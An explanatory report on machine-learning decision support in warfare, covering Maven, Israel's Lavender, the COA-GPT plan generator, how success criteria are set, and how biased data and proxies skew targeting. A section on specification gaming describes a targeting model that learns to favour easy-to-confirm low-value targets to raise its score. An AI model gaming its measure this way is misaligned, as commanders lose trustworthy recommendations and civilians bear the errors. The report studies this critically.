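# AI in military decision support: technical limits, human users and adversarial or complex environments as sources of risk

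## What are military decision support systems, and how are they used?

A military AI decision support system is software that uses machine learning to inform, propose or rank choices for a person to approve or reject. It may label a shape in drone video as a probable missile launcher, rank possible targets by priority, or compare several plans (called "courses of action" in the armed forces) for moving a brigade. The commander formally keeps the decision and can choose one of these plans or reject them all.

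Decision support is much older than AI. Staffs have long used computers to work out how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that gives the same answer every time. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of the field up to September 2024, distinguishes these older systems, which follow rules written by a programmer, from newer ones that extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data. It also sorts systems by whether they describe a situation, forecast what may happen next or recommend what to do, though one product often does all three. The review uses the word "support" with some reluctance, because the word assumes that the software helps, and many of the cases it covers seemed to show the software shrinking the human role.

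Decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as weapons that, once someone has activated them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. A decision support system stops short of applying force and gives its output to a person who can refuse it. Most of the diplomatic debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think that this has drawn attention away from uses that may matter more.

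The distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is also less clear in practice. Software with no connection to a weapon can still determine who is killed if the person reviewing its recommendations approves all of them.

### From sensor to approval

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding and identifying a possible target to approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. The Maven Smart System is the main American software platform for this work.

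Maven, a system developed by the American software company Palantir, takes in data such as drone video, satellite photographs and radio signals. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, a Tom's Hardware article, summarises Palantir's public demonstrations, according to which Maven draws on more than 150 sources. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects of military interest, such as launchers, and classify what they find. On the operator's map, yellow outlines mark potential targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that the force must not strike.

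Analysts compare the detection with other intelligence, and the launcher goes on a ranked list of candidate targets. Another component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes which aircraft or battery should attack it and with what munition. Other decision support tools estimate the likely damage to anything nearby. The commander sees the target, its rank, the proposed weapon and the damage estimate, then approves the strike, refuses it or asks for further review. After a strike, analysts assess the result and the cycle starts again.

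By the time a commander gives approval, software and analysts have already determined which objects appear on the screen, what they are called and which come first. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, and models are taking over this earlier work. Although a commander can reject a bad recommendation, there is no easy way to notice a good one that never reached the list.

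Targeting attracts most of the attention, but militaries also use the same techniques for other tasks. Warning systems search for signs of an impending attack. Planning tools compare courses of action, and wargaming models simulate how an adversary might respond to them. Logistics software schedules people, transport and ammunition. These uses don't kill anyone directly, but a forecast or a supply plan can shape a later decision to use force. In 2024, few public details were available about uses in national strategy. Nearly all the reported cases involved running operations and individual engagements.

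### How the models work

An image-recognition model is trained on labelled examples. People draw a box around each truck in thousands or millions of pictures and label it "truck". The model uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. At first the scores are useless. A training program measures how far they are from the human labels and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the scores match the labels well, and they may also be accurate on pictures that nobody labelled.

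Through this procedure, the model learns whatever pattern separated the trucks from everything else in the training pictures, not a definition of a truck. That pattern could be the outline of a cab or the dusty roads where those trucks happened to be.

The same method can be applied to people. According to reporting collected by Nadibaidze and colleagues, Israel's Lavender system learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the groups' armed wings. Skynet, an earlier US National Security Agency programme, reportedly scored Pakistani mobile-phone users in much the same way to find couriers for terrorist groups. The training labels for people are less certain than those for objects such as trucks, which people can usually agree on from a photograph. Whether a man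 belongs to an armed group is an intelligence judgement that may be wrong or out of date, but the model is trained as if it were correct.

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment of a sentence, and then train them further to follow instructions. An officer in a headquarters can therefore ask a question in ordinary English, get a summary of several hundred reports, or request three courses of action with the arguments for each. Maven includes one such model, Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over safety guardrails.

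The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warned that language models can produce false statements that sound confident, give made-up justifications and make users more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. Unlike an image detector, which returns a box and a score, a language model returns a paragraph of reasons, which can read just as well when the conclusion is wrong.

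### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 under Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, to help analysts get through drone video they could not watch fast enough. By the end of that year it was supporting operations against Islamic State. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and other companies, most prominently Palantir, took over. The video-labelling tool grew into the command-and-control platform described above. In February 2024 the US military relied on it for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said at the time that Maven found potential targets and that people checked them.

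Maven has grown quickly since then. The Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps had licensed the system only for certain commands, but on 1 October it extended access to the whole service, including the reserves.

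Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, which the United States calls Operation Epic Fury and which began around the end of February 2026. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures work out to about 500 targets a day in the first four days and roughly 340 a day over all 38.

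These figures come from officials who were promoting the system, and "used" and "helped" could describe many kinds of involvement. Neither count separates the targets that Maven's models found from those already on file that staffs only processed with it, and neither includes the number of mistakes. The figures still show that decision support had become the US military's normal way of running a large air campaign.

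On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own stable budget line, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, says he aims to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of American strategy. He also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's central AI office.

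It is less clear whether the change of status went through on time. In late November, Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, still described it as set in motion by a directive. By then a presidential order on terminology had renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme, even though the system had 100,000 users in wartime.

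Maven's use keeps spreading beyond targeting. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, by Stanley's count, it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data analysis systems. Stanley also named logistics, supply chains, readiness, budgeting and simulation as new uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A commander may soon find the target list, the munitions stock and the simulated outcome in one place, which is convenient, but a single bad data feed could then affect all of them.

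### Other armed forces

Israel began using these systems on a large scale earlier. Its military described the fighting in Gaza in May 2021 as the first AI war, and named systems that warned troops of attacks, mapped tunnels and generated targets. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it reportedly used at least three systems together: Gospel, which marks buildings; Lavender, which marks people; and Where's Daddy, which detects when a listed person enters his home. By its own figures, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war.

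The extent of the human role is disputed. Most of the detail comes from the magazine *+972* and its partner outlet Local Call. Their anonymous military sources said that approvals took about 20 seconds and involved little more than confirming that the target was male. The Israeli military responded that the systems are "merely tools" for cross-referencing intelligence and that human analysts always identify the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues collected both accounts but could not verify either.

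Ukraine's systems came from volunteers, start-ups and foreign companies. Palantir's software combines commercial satellite images, heat sensors and drone footage into a digital model of the battlefield. A volunteer group built the artillery application Kropyva in 2014, and 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it. It is unclear how much of this is AI in any strict sense. At least one expert has described this type of software as traditional, and the same doubt applies to many systems elsewhere that their makers advertise as intelligent.

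Chinese capabilities are harder to judge from outside. A state-owned military electronics group and the internet company Baidu set up a joint laboratory for "intelligent command and control", and in 2020 the same group exhibited a combat simulator that appears to predict the injuries and secondary effects of different weapons. Such announcements are evidence of intent, but weak evidence of what Chinese units have in service. In 2023, NATO's science organisation tested ANTICIPE, a French decision aid with a built-in wargame, and in March 2025 the alliance acquired its own version of Maven.

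### Why armed forces want them

The most obvious reason to use decision support systems is that militaries collect more data than any staff could review. By 2019, American drones had gathered more than four million hours of video in the Middle East. Every new sensor adds more, and an image is useless to a commander if nobody examines it in time.

Decision support systems are also meant to speed up decisions. Officers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised this model, and officers expect the side that completes the loop faster to win. Demonstrating Maven in March 2026, Stanley said the sequence he had just run through used to take hours. The head of Israel's armed forces claimed in 2022 that, with the help of AI, his target division identified as many targets in a month as it previously had in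 a year.

Decision support systems may also reduce the number of people needed for targeting. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a cell that had needed 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Tom's Hardware relays that comparison along with a claim by the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The two figures were not meant to be combined, but if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks and no second reviewer.

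The Red Cross is wary of military AI, but it has accepted that these systems' faster and broader analysis may help commanders comply with the laws of war and reduce the danger to civilians. A system could flag a school that an analyst had missed, suggest a smaller munition, or give people in a danger zone an earlier warning to leave.

Volume, speed and staffing improve almost as soon as the software works. Whether fewer civilians die depends on whether a force uses the time it saves to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets. One Israeli source told *+972* that his unit was judged by the number of targets it produced. If that account is right, the unit used the time it saved to produce more targets.

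### Three sources of risk

Failures in decision support can come from the technology, its users or the environment they work in. The technology may fail because its goal was badly chosen, its data is poor, or conditions differ from those its model was trained on. Users may trust an output too much or too little, or lack the time to check it. In the environment, an adversary may plant decoys or corrupt data. Even without an adversary, systems may be so closely linked that an error in one spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.

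Other writers divide the subject differently. Puscas's *AI and International Security* (2023), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the technology's risks into safety, cybersecurity and human–machine interaction. It adds a second group for effects on global security, which covers miscalculation, escalation and the proliferation of weapons. CSET's 2025 framework, intended for commanders deciding whether to use a system, covers scope, data and human–machine interaction. The table places some typical failures in each scheme.

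| Failure | Three sources | Puscas (UNIDIR) | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained in one setting misreads another | Technology | Safety | Scope |
| A tool forecasts an enemy's intentions with too much certainty | Technology | Miscalculation, in the second cluster | Scope |
| An analyst accepts a wrong output without checking | Users | Human–machine interaction | Human–machine interaction |
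| An adversary feeds the system false data | Environment | Cybersecurity | Data |
| An error runs through several linked systems | Environment | No heading of its own; may lead to escalation | No heading of its own |

All three schemes put the human user in a separate category of risk, so there is little disagreement that a sound model can still lead to a bad decision. They differ in how they classify the adversary. CSET counts enemy deception among the reasons data may be skewed, which suits a commander who cares more about whether to trust the system's output than about why it is wrong. Puscas treats deliberate attack as its own category, which fits her purpose because states might negotiate about attacks in a way they cannot about bad data.

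The last row of the table is the main reason for using a heading as broad as "environment". An error can spread through linked systems without an attacker, a careless user or an unusually poor model, and a scheme with no place for such errors encourages people to blame one of these anyway. The drawback is that the heading groups sabotage with plain complexity, although the two need quite different remedies. The headings also overlap. When a model fails on unfamiliar terrain, the terrain has exposed a technical weakness, and an event such as the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war can raise questions under every heading. Puscas likewise calls her own categories "interrelated and mutually reinforcing".

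## Can a system be told what counts as success in war?

A success criterion is the measurable goal people use to train a system and to rank or judge its output. For the truck detector described earlier, the criterion is a match with the human labels. Without a criterion, training would have no error to reduce.

Some systems learn from points instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulated world, collects points for the results and adjusts itself to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Someone must first decide how many points each result earns. Software that only ranks finished plans also needs a measure of what makes one plan better than another. An officer can ask a language model for "the best" plan without defining "best", but the answer then depends on whatever the model's training text and instructions associate with good plans, and nobody in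 the headquarters chose those associations.

War seldom has a single measure of success. A commander may want to take a town, spare its residents, keep soldiers alive and avoid drawing in a neighbouring state. There is no agreed way to weigh these aims against each other, and governments often change their minds about them during a war.

### Which answers can people check?

The difficulty of defining success for a system varies greatly with the task. Suppose an image model labels a shape as a missile launcher. Operators may not know immediately whether the label is right, but Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, that they can in principle verify it and retrain the model if it was wrong. A drone can fly lower, or a patrol can inspect the wreck. Such checks don't always happen in war, but when they do, they give developers a new label that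 can be used to improve the model.

Ranking courses of action is harder because the aims conflict and the commander carries out only one plan. If a brigade crosses a river at the northern bridge and loses a third of its vehicles, nobody learns what would have happened at the southern one. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best available, while a successful one may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Training a model on results alone would penalise some good plans for bad luck. Luck would average out over millions of similar cases, but battles are few and differ from one another.

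An opponent's intent may be impossible to check. If a system gives a 70 percent chance that troops gathering at a border will attack, and they don't, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the 30 cases in 100 in which no attack comes. The adversary may also have planned an attack and called it off after seeing the defender mobilise. Historians might find the answer in archives decades later, or learn that the leaders had never made up their minds. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between "puzzles", which have a right answer that more data can help find, and "mysteries", which have no such answer.

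Pfaff concludes that for mysteries, commanders should ask whether people, models and tools together fit their surroundings well enough to notice changes and revise their explanations, rather than whether a model is reliable by itself. This is sensible advice for running a headquarters, but commanders still need a criterion for success. Pfaff compares a well-fitted force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive, but a commander has to decide how much is enough for the force.

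### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay give the best-known account of how to divide this work between people and machines. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction depends on. Both are often missing in war, so they expect armed forces that rely more on AI to need more human judgment too.

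In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from what is available. Naming a blurred vehicle is a prediction, and so is estimating whether a bridge will hold a tank. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs", which means deciding how much each possible result is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgment to bread and butter, because when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter to go with it.

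The idea comes from an economic model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Working out the risky action's payoff, which the model calls judgment, takes effort, and the decision-maker has to do it separately for each state. Prediction and judgment complement each other as long as judgment is not too difficult.

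Suppose a commander is considering a strike on a launcher near a clinic, and the decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the clinic is occupied and whether the launcher is loaded. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and no staff will have decided beforehand what a strike would be worth in each. Even a perfect forecast of which combination holds would therefore not settle whether to strike.

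If commanders can define the payoffs in advance, they can apply one judgment to many cases, which tends to move power towards the top of an organisation. If they can't, somebody, often a junior officer, has to judge each case as it arises. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how hard this judgment is and how much data exists.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
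| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

The cell for targeting errors shows that a clear goal is not enough. "Destroy the enemy's launchers" is clear, but a system with few good pictures of launchers will fire missiles at other things. Most decision support belongs in the cell for intelligence and planning, where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the machine.

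Prediction and judgment are hard to separate in practice. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machines that analyse and humans who decide to become increasingly blurred. Plan-writing software is a good reason to agree with him. A forecast of casualties is a prediction, but a ranked list of plans also depends on someone's view of how much each outcome is worth, and a language model can present both in the same fluent paragraph.

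### When a number replaces the aim

Planners who can't measure an aim directly usually pick a proxy, a quantity they can measure and hope will rise and fall with the aim. In Vietnam, American commanders had no front line to track, and capturing ground or cities revealed little about who was winning. The count of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress under Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, who had brought his faith in quantitative management from the Ford Motor Company.

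In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) writes that units exaggerated the enemy's casualties and played down their own to please their superiors, and that even an honest count would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting. Gallitelli cites General Douglas Kinnard's *The War Managers*, which found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

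If that figure is right, an army can keep using a measure that hardly any of its commanders believe in. The count was easy to collect and compare, and superiors rewarded it. Drone video of each strike could now expose false reports, which might prevent some of the damage. But even accurate counts would have measured the wrong thing, and officers might have trusted them more because they were accurate.

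In machine learning, specification gaming occurs when a model satisfies the stated measure but misses the aim behind it. Training reinforces any behaviour that scores well on the measure, so this can happen without any dishonesty. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives the example of a system that learns to prioritise low-value targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones.

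Suppose developers reward a targeting model whenever analysts confirm one of its recommendations within five minutes. Analysts can quickly confirm a supply truck parked in the open, but they may need days to confirm a hidden command post. After enough training, the model would recommend mostly trucks, and its confirmation rate would rise without any added disruption to enemy command. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that researchers have observed such failures in advanced models in experiments, which is weaker evidence than a case from a working targeting system. People respond to the same kind of incentive, as in the Israeli unit whose superiors reportedly judged it by the number of targets it produced.

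### How researchers score plan-generating systems

COA-GPT, built by Goecks and Waytowich (2024) at the US Army's research laboratory, is one of the few plan generators with published results. They gave a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a description of the mission, the terrain and every unit, along with excerpts from military doctrine, and the model returned a plan within seconds. They tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units faced 17 enemy units across a river. The mission was to cross by several bridges, destroy all the hostile forces and then seize an objective called Lion East.

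A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and 10 for each friendly unit lost. The published list includes no points for seizing Lion East, the purpose of the operation, and no penalty for harm to civilians.

This scoring produces some odd results. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy unit and then dies adds 10 points, the same as a unit that crosses and survives without firing. Pulling a unit in trouble back from the far bank loses 10 points, the same as leaving it there to die. No army would adopt those values as general policy, and Goecks and Waytowich don't suggest that one should. They needed a common scale to compare their system with earlier ones.

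Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all the earlier AI programs. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average. But with or without feedback, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the human expert lost the fewest.

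Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses occurred because COA-GPT gave each unit a single order at the start, whereas the other programs and the human could steer their units throughout. The losses are therefore not evidence of specification gaming, especially as the language model had not trained on this score. They do show how a plan can get a higher combined score while doing worse on something a commander cares about a great deal. Readers can see this only because the paper also reports casualties separately.

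The model's instructions also required every plan to be "acceptable", meaning that it balances cost and risk against the advantage gained. They did not specify where that balance lies, so the model had to determine it.

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a more elaborate design. A language model would extract the mission, its purpose and the desired end state from the higher headquarters' written order. Other models would update a map of enemy positions. The system would then wargame each friendly plan against the enemy plan it rated most likely, and compare the results on measures such as probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability. It would also explain where each plan gained or lost its advantage.

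Taking the success criteria from the commander's order is a strength of the design because the criteria still come from a human. But officers write orders for other officers, who fill in the gaps. In one sample order, a battalion must seize an objective at 0600 "in order to prevent enemy advance". Software could easily check whether the battalion had arrived on time, but judging whether it had prevented an advance requires knowing what the enemy would otherwise have done. The order also doesn't specify how many soldiers it is worth losing to take the objective.

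Park and colleagues give no weights for combining their measures and have yet to validate the design. The system would evaluate every friendly plan against the same predicted enemy plan, so the whole ranking would also depend on a guess about the enemy's intent, which is the hardest of the system's outputs to check. They leave strategy out of the design because it involves diplomacy and politics. This keeps the engineering manageable, but governments use diplomatic and political considerations to decide whether a battle was worth winning.

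### Choosing the weights

An invented example shows how much can depend on a missing weight. A commander has two plans for clearing a town. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of success and a harm score of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plan B has a 0.7 chance of success and a harm score of 0.2. The software ranks them with this formula:

score = w × success − (1 − w) × harm

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much success counts relative to harm. Plan A scores 1.4w − 0.5 and plan B scores 0.9w − 0.2. Plan A therefore scores higher only if 0.5w is greater than 0.3, or w is greater than 0.6.

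| w | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.43 | A |

The forecasts are identical in every row, so whoever set w has made the decision. That person may have been a contractor's engineer, months earlier, and a commander who sees only "Plan A: recommended" would have no way of knowing. An article in War on the Rocks describes this kind of trade-off as both an ethical and a military judgment, since it assigns a value to both lives and the objective.

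A better forecast can't replace that judgment. If further analysis cut plan A's chance of success to 0.85, w would have to exceed about 0.67 for plan A to be the better choice. The commander would know that threshold more precisely, but would still have to decide whether to give success that much weight.

Which harms to count is another hidden choice in the harm scale. Suppose a developer counts deaths but not injuries, and both plans' harm scores fall by half. Plan A now wins whenever w exceeds about 0.43, so at a weight of 0.5 the recommendation switches from B to A, even though the weight is unchanged and the same people would be hurt.

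Commanders can avoid some of this with a fixed limit. If they refuse any plan with a harm score above 0.3, plan B ranks first at every value of w. Rules of engagement, the instructions on when troops may use force, work in a similar way, and Goldfarb and Lindsay count them as part of judgment. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide how to rank the plans below it. Software could at least show the commander that plan A ranks first only when w is above 0.6, instead of presenting it as the best plan. That would be simple with two plans and two measures but much harder with dozens of plans and ten measures.

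### Human staffs have vague aims too

Supporters of these systems can fairly reply that human decisions have the same problems. Commanders have always sacrificed lives for ground without writing down how they weigh one against the other, and they do it while tired and under pressure. People also invented the body count and falsified it. If the weight a system gives to lives and ground is written down, a lawyer, a minister or a later inquiry can at least read it and object, which they cannot do with a general's instinct.

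The reply refutes the claim that vague aims are a reason to keep software out of a headquarters, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. A staff officer with an unclear order can ask what the commander meant, and may realise that the aim has changed because ceasefire talks began that morning. A weight in a program stays the same until someone remembers to change it. An officer with poor judgment also affects only the plans they work on, while a bad default in a system as widely used as Maven could affect rankings across a whole force.

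The advantage of a written weight also depends on the system having one. A language model that drafts plans has no single setting for how much a life counts. Any trade-off it makes comes from its parameters and the wording of the request, so an inquiry might find nothing more definite than it would in the general's instinct.

### Narrow questions and wargames

Staffs could avoid much of the problem of defining success by asking a system narrower questions. They could ask how much fuel a brigade needs to reach a river, or which roads have flooded, rather than which plan is best. They can check the answers, and the commander still decides the trade-offs. This is probably the most useful remedy, and it fits the logistics cell in Goldfarb and Lindsay's table.

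Even a yes-or-no question can involve a trade-off. A launcher detector gives each object a score, and somebody must choose how high the score has to be before the system marks the object as a launcher. A lower threshold catches more launchers but marks more buses as launchers. Choosing the threshold means deciding how many wrongly marked buses are acceptable for each launcher found, which test statistics can't determine.

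Johnson goes further and argues that restricting AI to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects, partly because small disputes can have large political consequences. His case is theoretical, and "little" seems too strong, since a fuel estimate that a quartermaster can check is clearly safer than a campaign plan written by a machine. But he is right that tactical answers together have strategic effects that nobody asked about. For example, a system could correctly identify a thousand launchers without anyone knowing whether destroying them all would make an adversary negotiate or fire the ones it had left.

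A commander can try only one plan, but a wargame simulator can run the northern and southern crossings thousands of times. One of the programs in the COA-GPT comparison had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Some evidence also supports models of combat. Gallitelli cites a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which its compiler uses to argue that force ratios and casualty estimates help explain who wins.

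But a wargame's designers choose how it is scored, as with the points for crossing bridges, and how the opponent behaves. In the COA-GPT test, the enemy's ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired when friendly forces came within range. Goecks and Waytowich want future simulations to represent the enemy commander's intentions and strategy, which would require someone to decide what that commander wants.

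Other important factors may be impossible to measure. Gallitelli quotes a 1988 US congressional publication on one combat model, which concluded that no one can quantify leadership, morale or tactical competence, although all three affect the outcome. He also retells a story, probably invented, in which Pentagon officials entered their counts of ships, tanks and helicopters into a computer in 1967 to find out when they would win in Vietnam, and it calculated that they had won in 1965.

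Park and colleagues hope to make wargames more realistic by training them on historical combat data and on plans that officers judged best in tactical discussions. The simulator would then learn what counts as a good plan from the combat records and the officers' choices, including any mistakes in either.

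## What happens when a system trained on past wars meets a different one?

Armed forces train many of their models on old drone video, intelligence files and target lists. The people who made these records may have watched some places more than others or written down suspicions as facts. A model trained on such records repeats their errors, a problem known as encoded historical bias. Even accurate records of one war can lead to errors if the next takes place in different terrain against a different enemy. This difference between the training data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift.

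Ordinary testing often misses both problems. Developers usually test a model on a part of their data that they held back from training. If all the data is skewed in the same way, or comes from the same desert, the model can score very well on the test and still fail in the field.

### How old mistakes get into a model

Researchers use the word "bias" in two senses. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), illustrates the neutral sense with a self-driving car that learns from London data and therefore drives best in London. Nobody objects to this kind of bias when developers tune a detector to one type of enemy tank. In the other sense, a system performs systematically and unfairly worse for some groups of people. Governments have mostly raised this second kind in diplomatic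 talks.

An unrepresentative sample is the simplest cause. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a tool for recognising protected buildings whose developers treated Western architecture, such as churches, as typical of civilian buildings everywhere. It could easily miss a shrine in another country. SIPRI's 2025 report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a model that fails to detect people in wheelchairs because it was trained on no pictures of them. According to the report, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent of a population in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict, so data from before a war would leave out many of them.

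These errors can harm civilians when a system marks them as threats or fails to detect them. Failing to detect civilians lowers the estimate of civilian harm that a commander sees before approving a strike. For instance, a tool that uses phone activity to estimate how many people are in a building would undercount families without phones.

SIPRI drew these examples from earlier literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. The examples explain how a system could fail, but they don't measure how often systems in service fail.

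Even a representative sample is of little use if its labels are wrong. Suppose analysts have listed 1,000 men as couriers for an armed group, and 200 of them are innocent. A model trained on that list also learns whatever made those 200 men look suspicious. If developers then test it on other entries from the same files, they will score it as correct when it repeats the analysts' mistakes.

Even a target list with no false entries can be skewed. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a dataset may correctly record where a force has struck terrorist cells. But if the force watched some areas more closely, it will have found and struck more cells there. A model trained on that dataset learns where the force looked as well as where the cells were.

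### Proxies and feedback

Fighters in many wars wear no uniform, so developers need proxies for membership of an armed group. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer might treat as a sign of enemy status although migrant workers in the same area also use them heavily. Similarly, a group of men carrying rifles could be fighters, hunters or wedding guests.

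Age and sex are cruder proxies, and armed forces relied on them long before machine learning. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the practice of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. Deleting age and sex from the data may not help much, because a model can infer similar information from other data. For example, if young men in a district share a mobile network and travel at the same hours, a model can use those patterns to single them out.

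Operations then produce new data, which can reinforce the old pattern. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of hidden arms caches, and soldiers find one cache for every ten searches in each. If they carry out 80 searches in district A and 20 in district B, they find eight caches in A and two in B. A model trained on these counts rates A four times as dangerous as B. If the staff then assign searches in proportion to the ratings, they get the same result the next month. If they assign every search to A, B disappears from the new data. In both cases, the new data are accurate but do not correct the model's error.

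Strikes can corrupt the labels more directly. If a force records every man it kills in a marked house as a militant, each strike adds an example that seems to confirm the model. Finding the mistakes requires someone to investigate afterwards. In March 2026 Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. That person has to find errors from a campaign with thousands of targets.

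### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) is the most detailed public account of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people by how closely they resemble known militants. The article draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that this would lead Lavender to select other people with civilian patterns of communication. Sources said Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

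The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a machine similar to Lavender in a book he published under a pen name. Among the signs he listed that could count against a person were changing phones every few months and moving house often. He didn't name Lavender, so it is uncertain whether Lavender used these signs. If it did, the war would have made its scores less reliable. Hundreds of thousands of people were fleeing their homes and, one source said, Palestinians were changing phones all the time, so habits that might have set militants apart before the war would have become common to much of the population.

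About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. According to the sources, the army then authorised officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence, which left only a 20-second check that the target was male. One officer, whom +972 calls B., said his superiors constantly demanded more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough score, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

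The Israeli military, the IDF, rejects this account. It repeated that analysts must verify every target, and told the *Guardian* that the so-called system is "simply a database", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one.

The denial of any such prediction is hard to accept as it stands. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021. The lecture isn't evidence of how officers treated the scores after October 2023. The evidence on that point is the accounts of six anonymous officers, set against an official statement about what the rules require. Both could be accurate, since officers may not follow a rule that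 requires independent verification.

The officers also told +972 that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure. One said the mass bombing of junior militants had lasted only a week or two. Outside researchers have had trouble learning more. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, the organisation sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings months later.

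### Why most of a list can be wrong when the error rate is low

An error rate means little without knowing how common the target is in the population. Consider an invented region with 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are combatants. A classifier finds 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers sound good, but they produce this list:

- correct flags: 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000
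- wrong flags: 0.05 × 980,000 = 49,000
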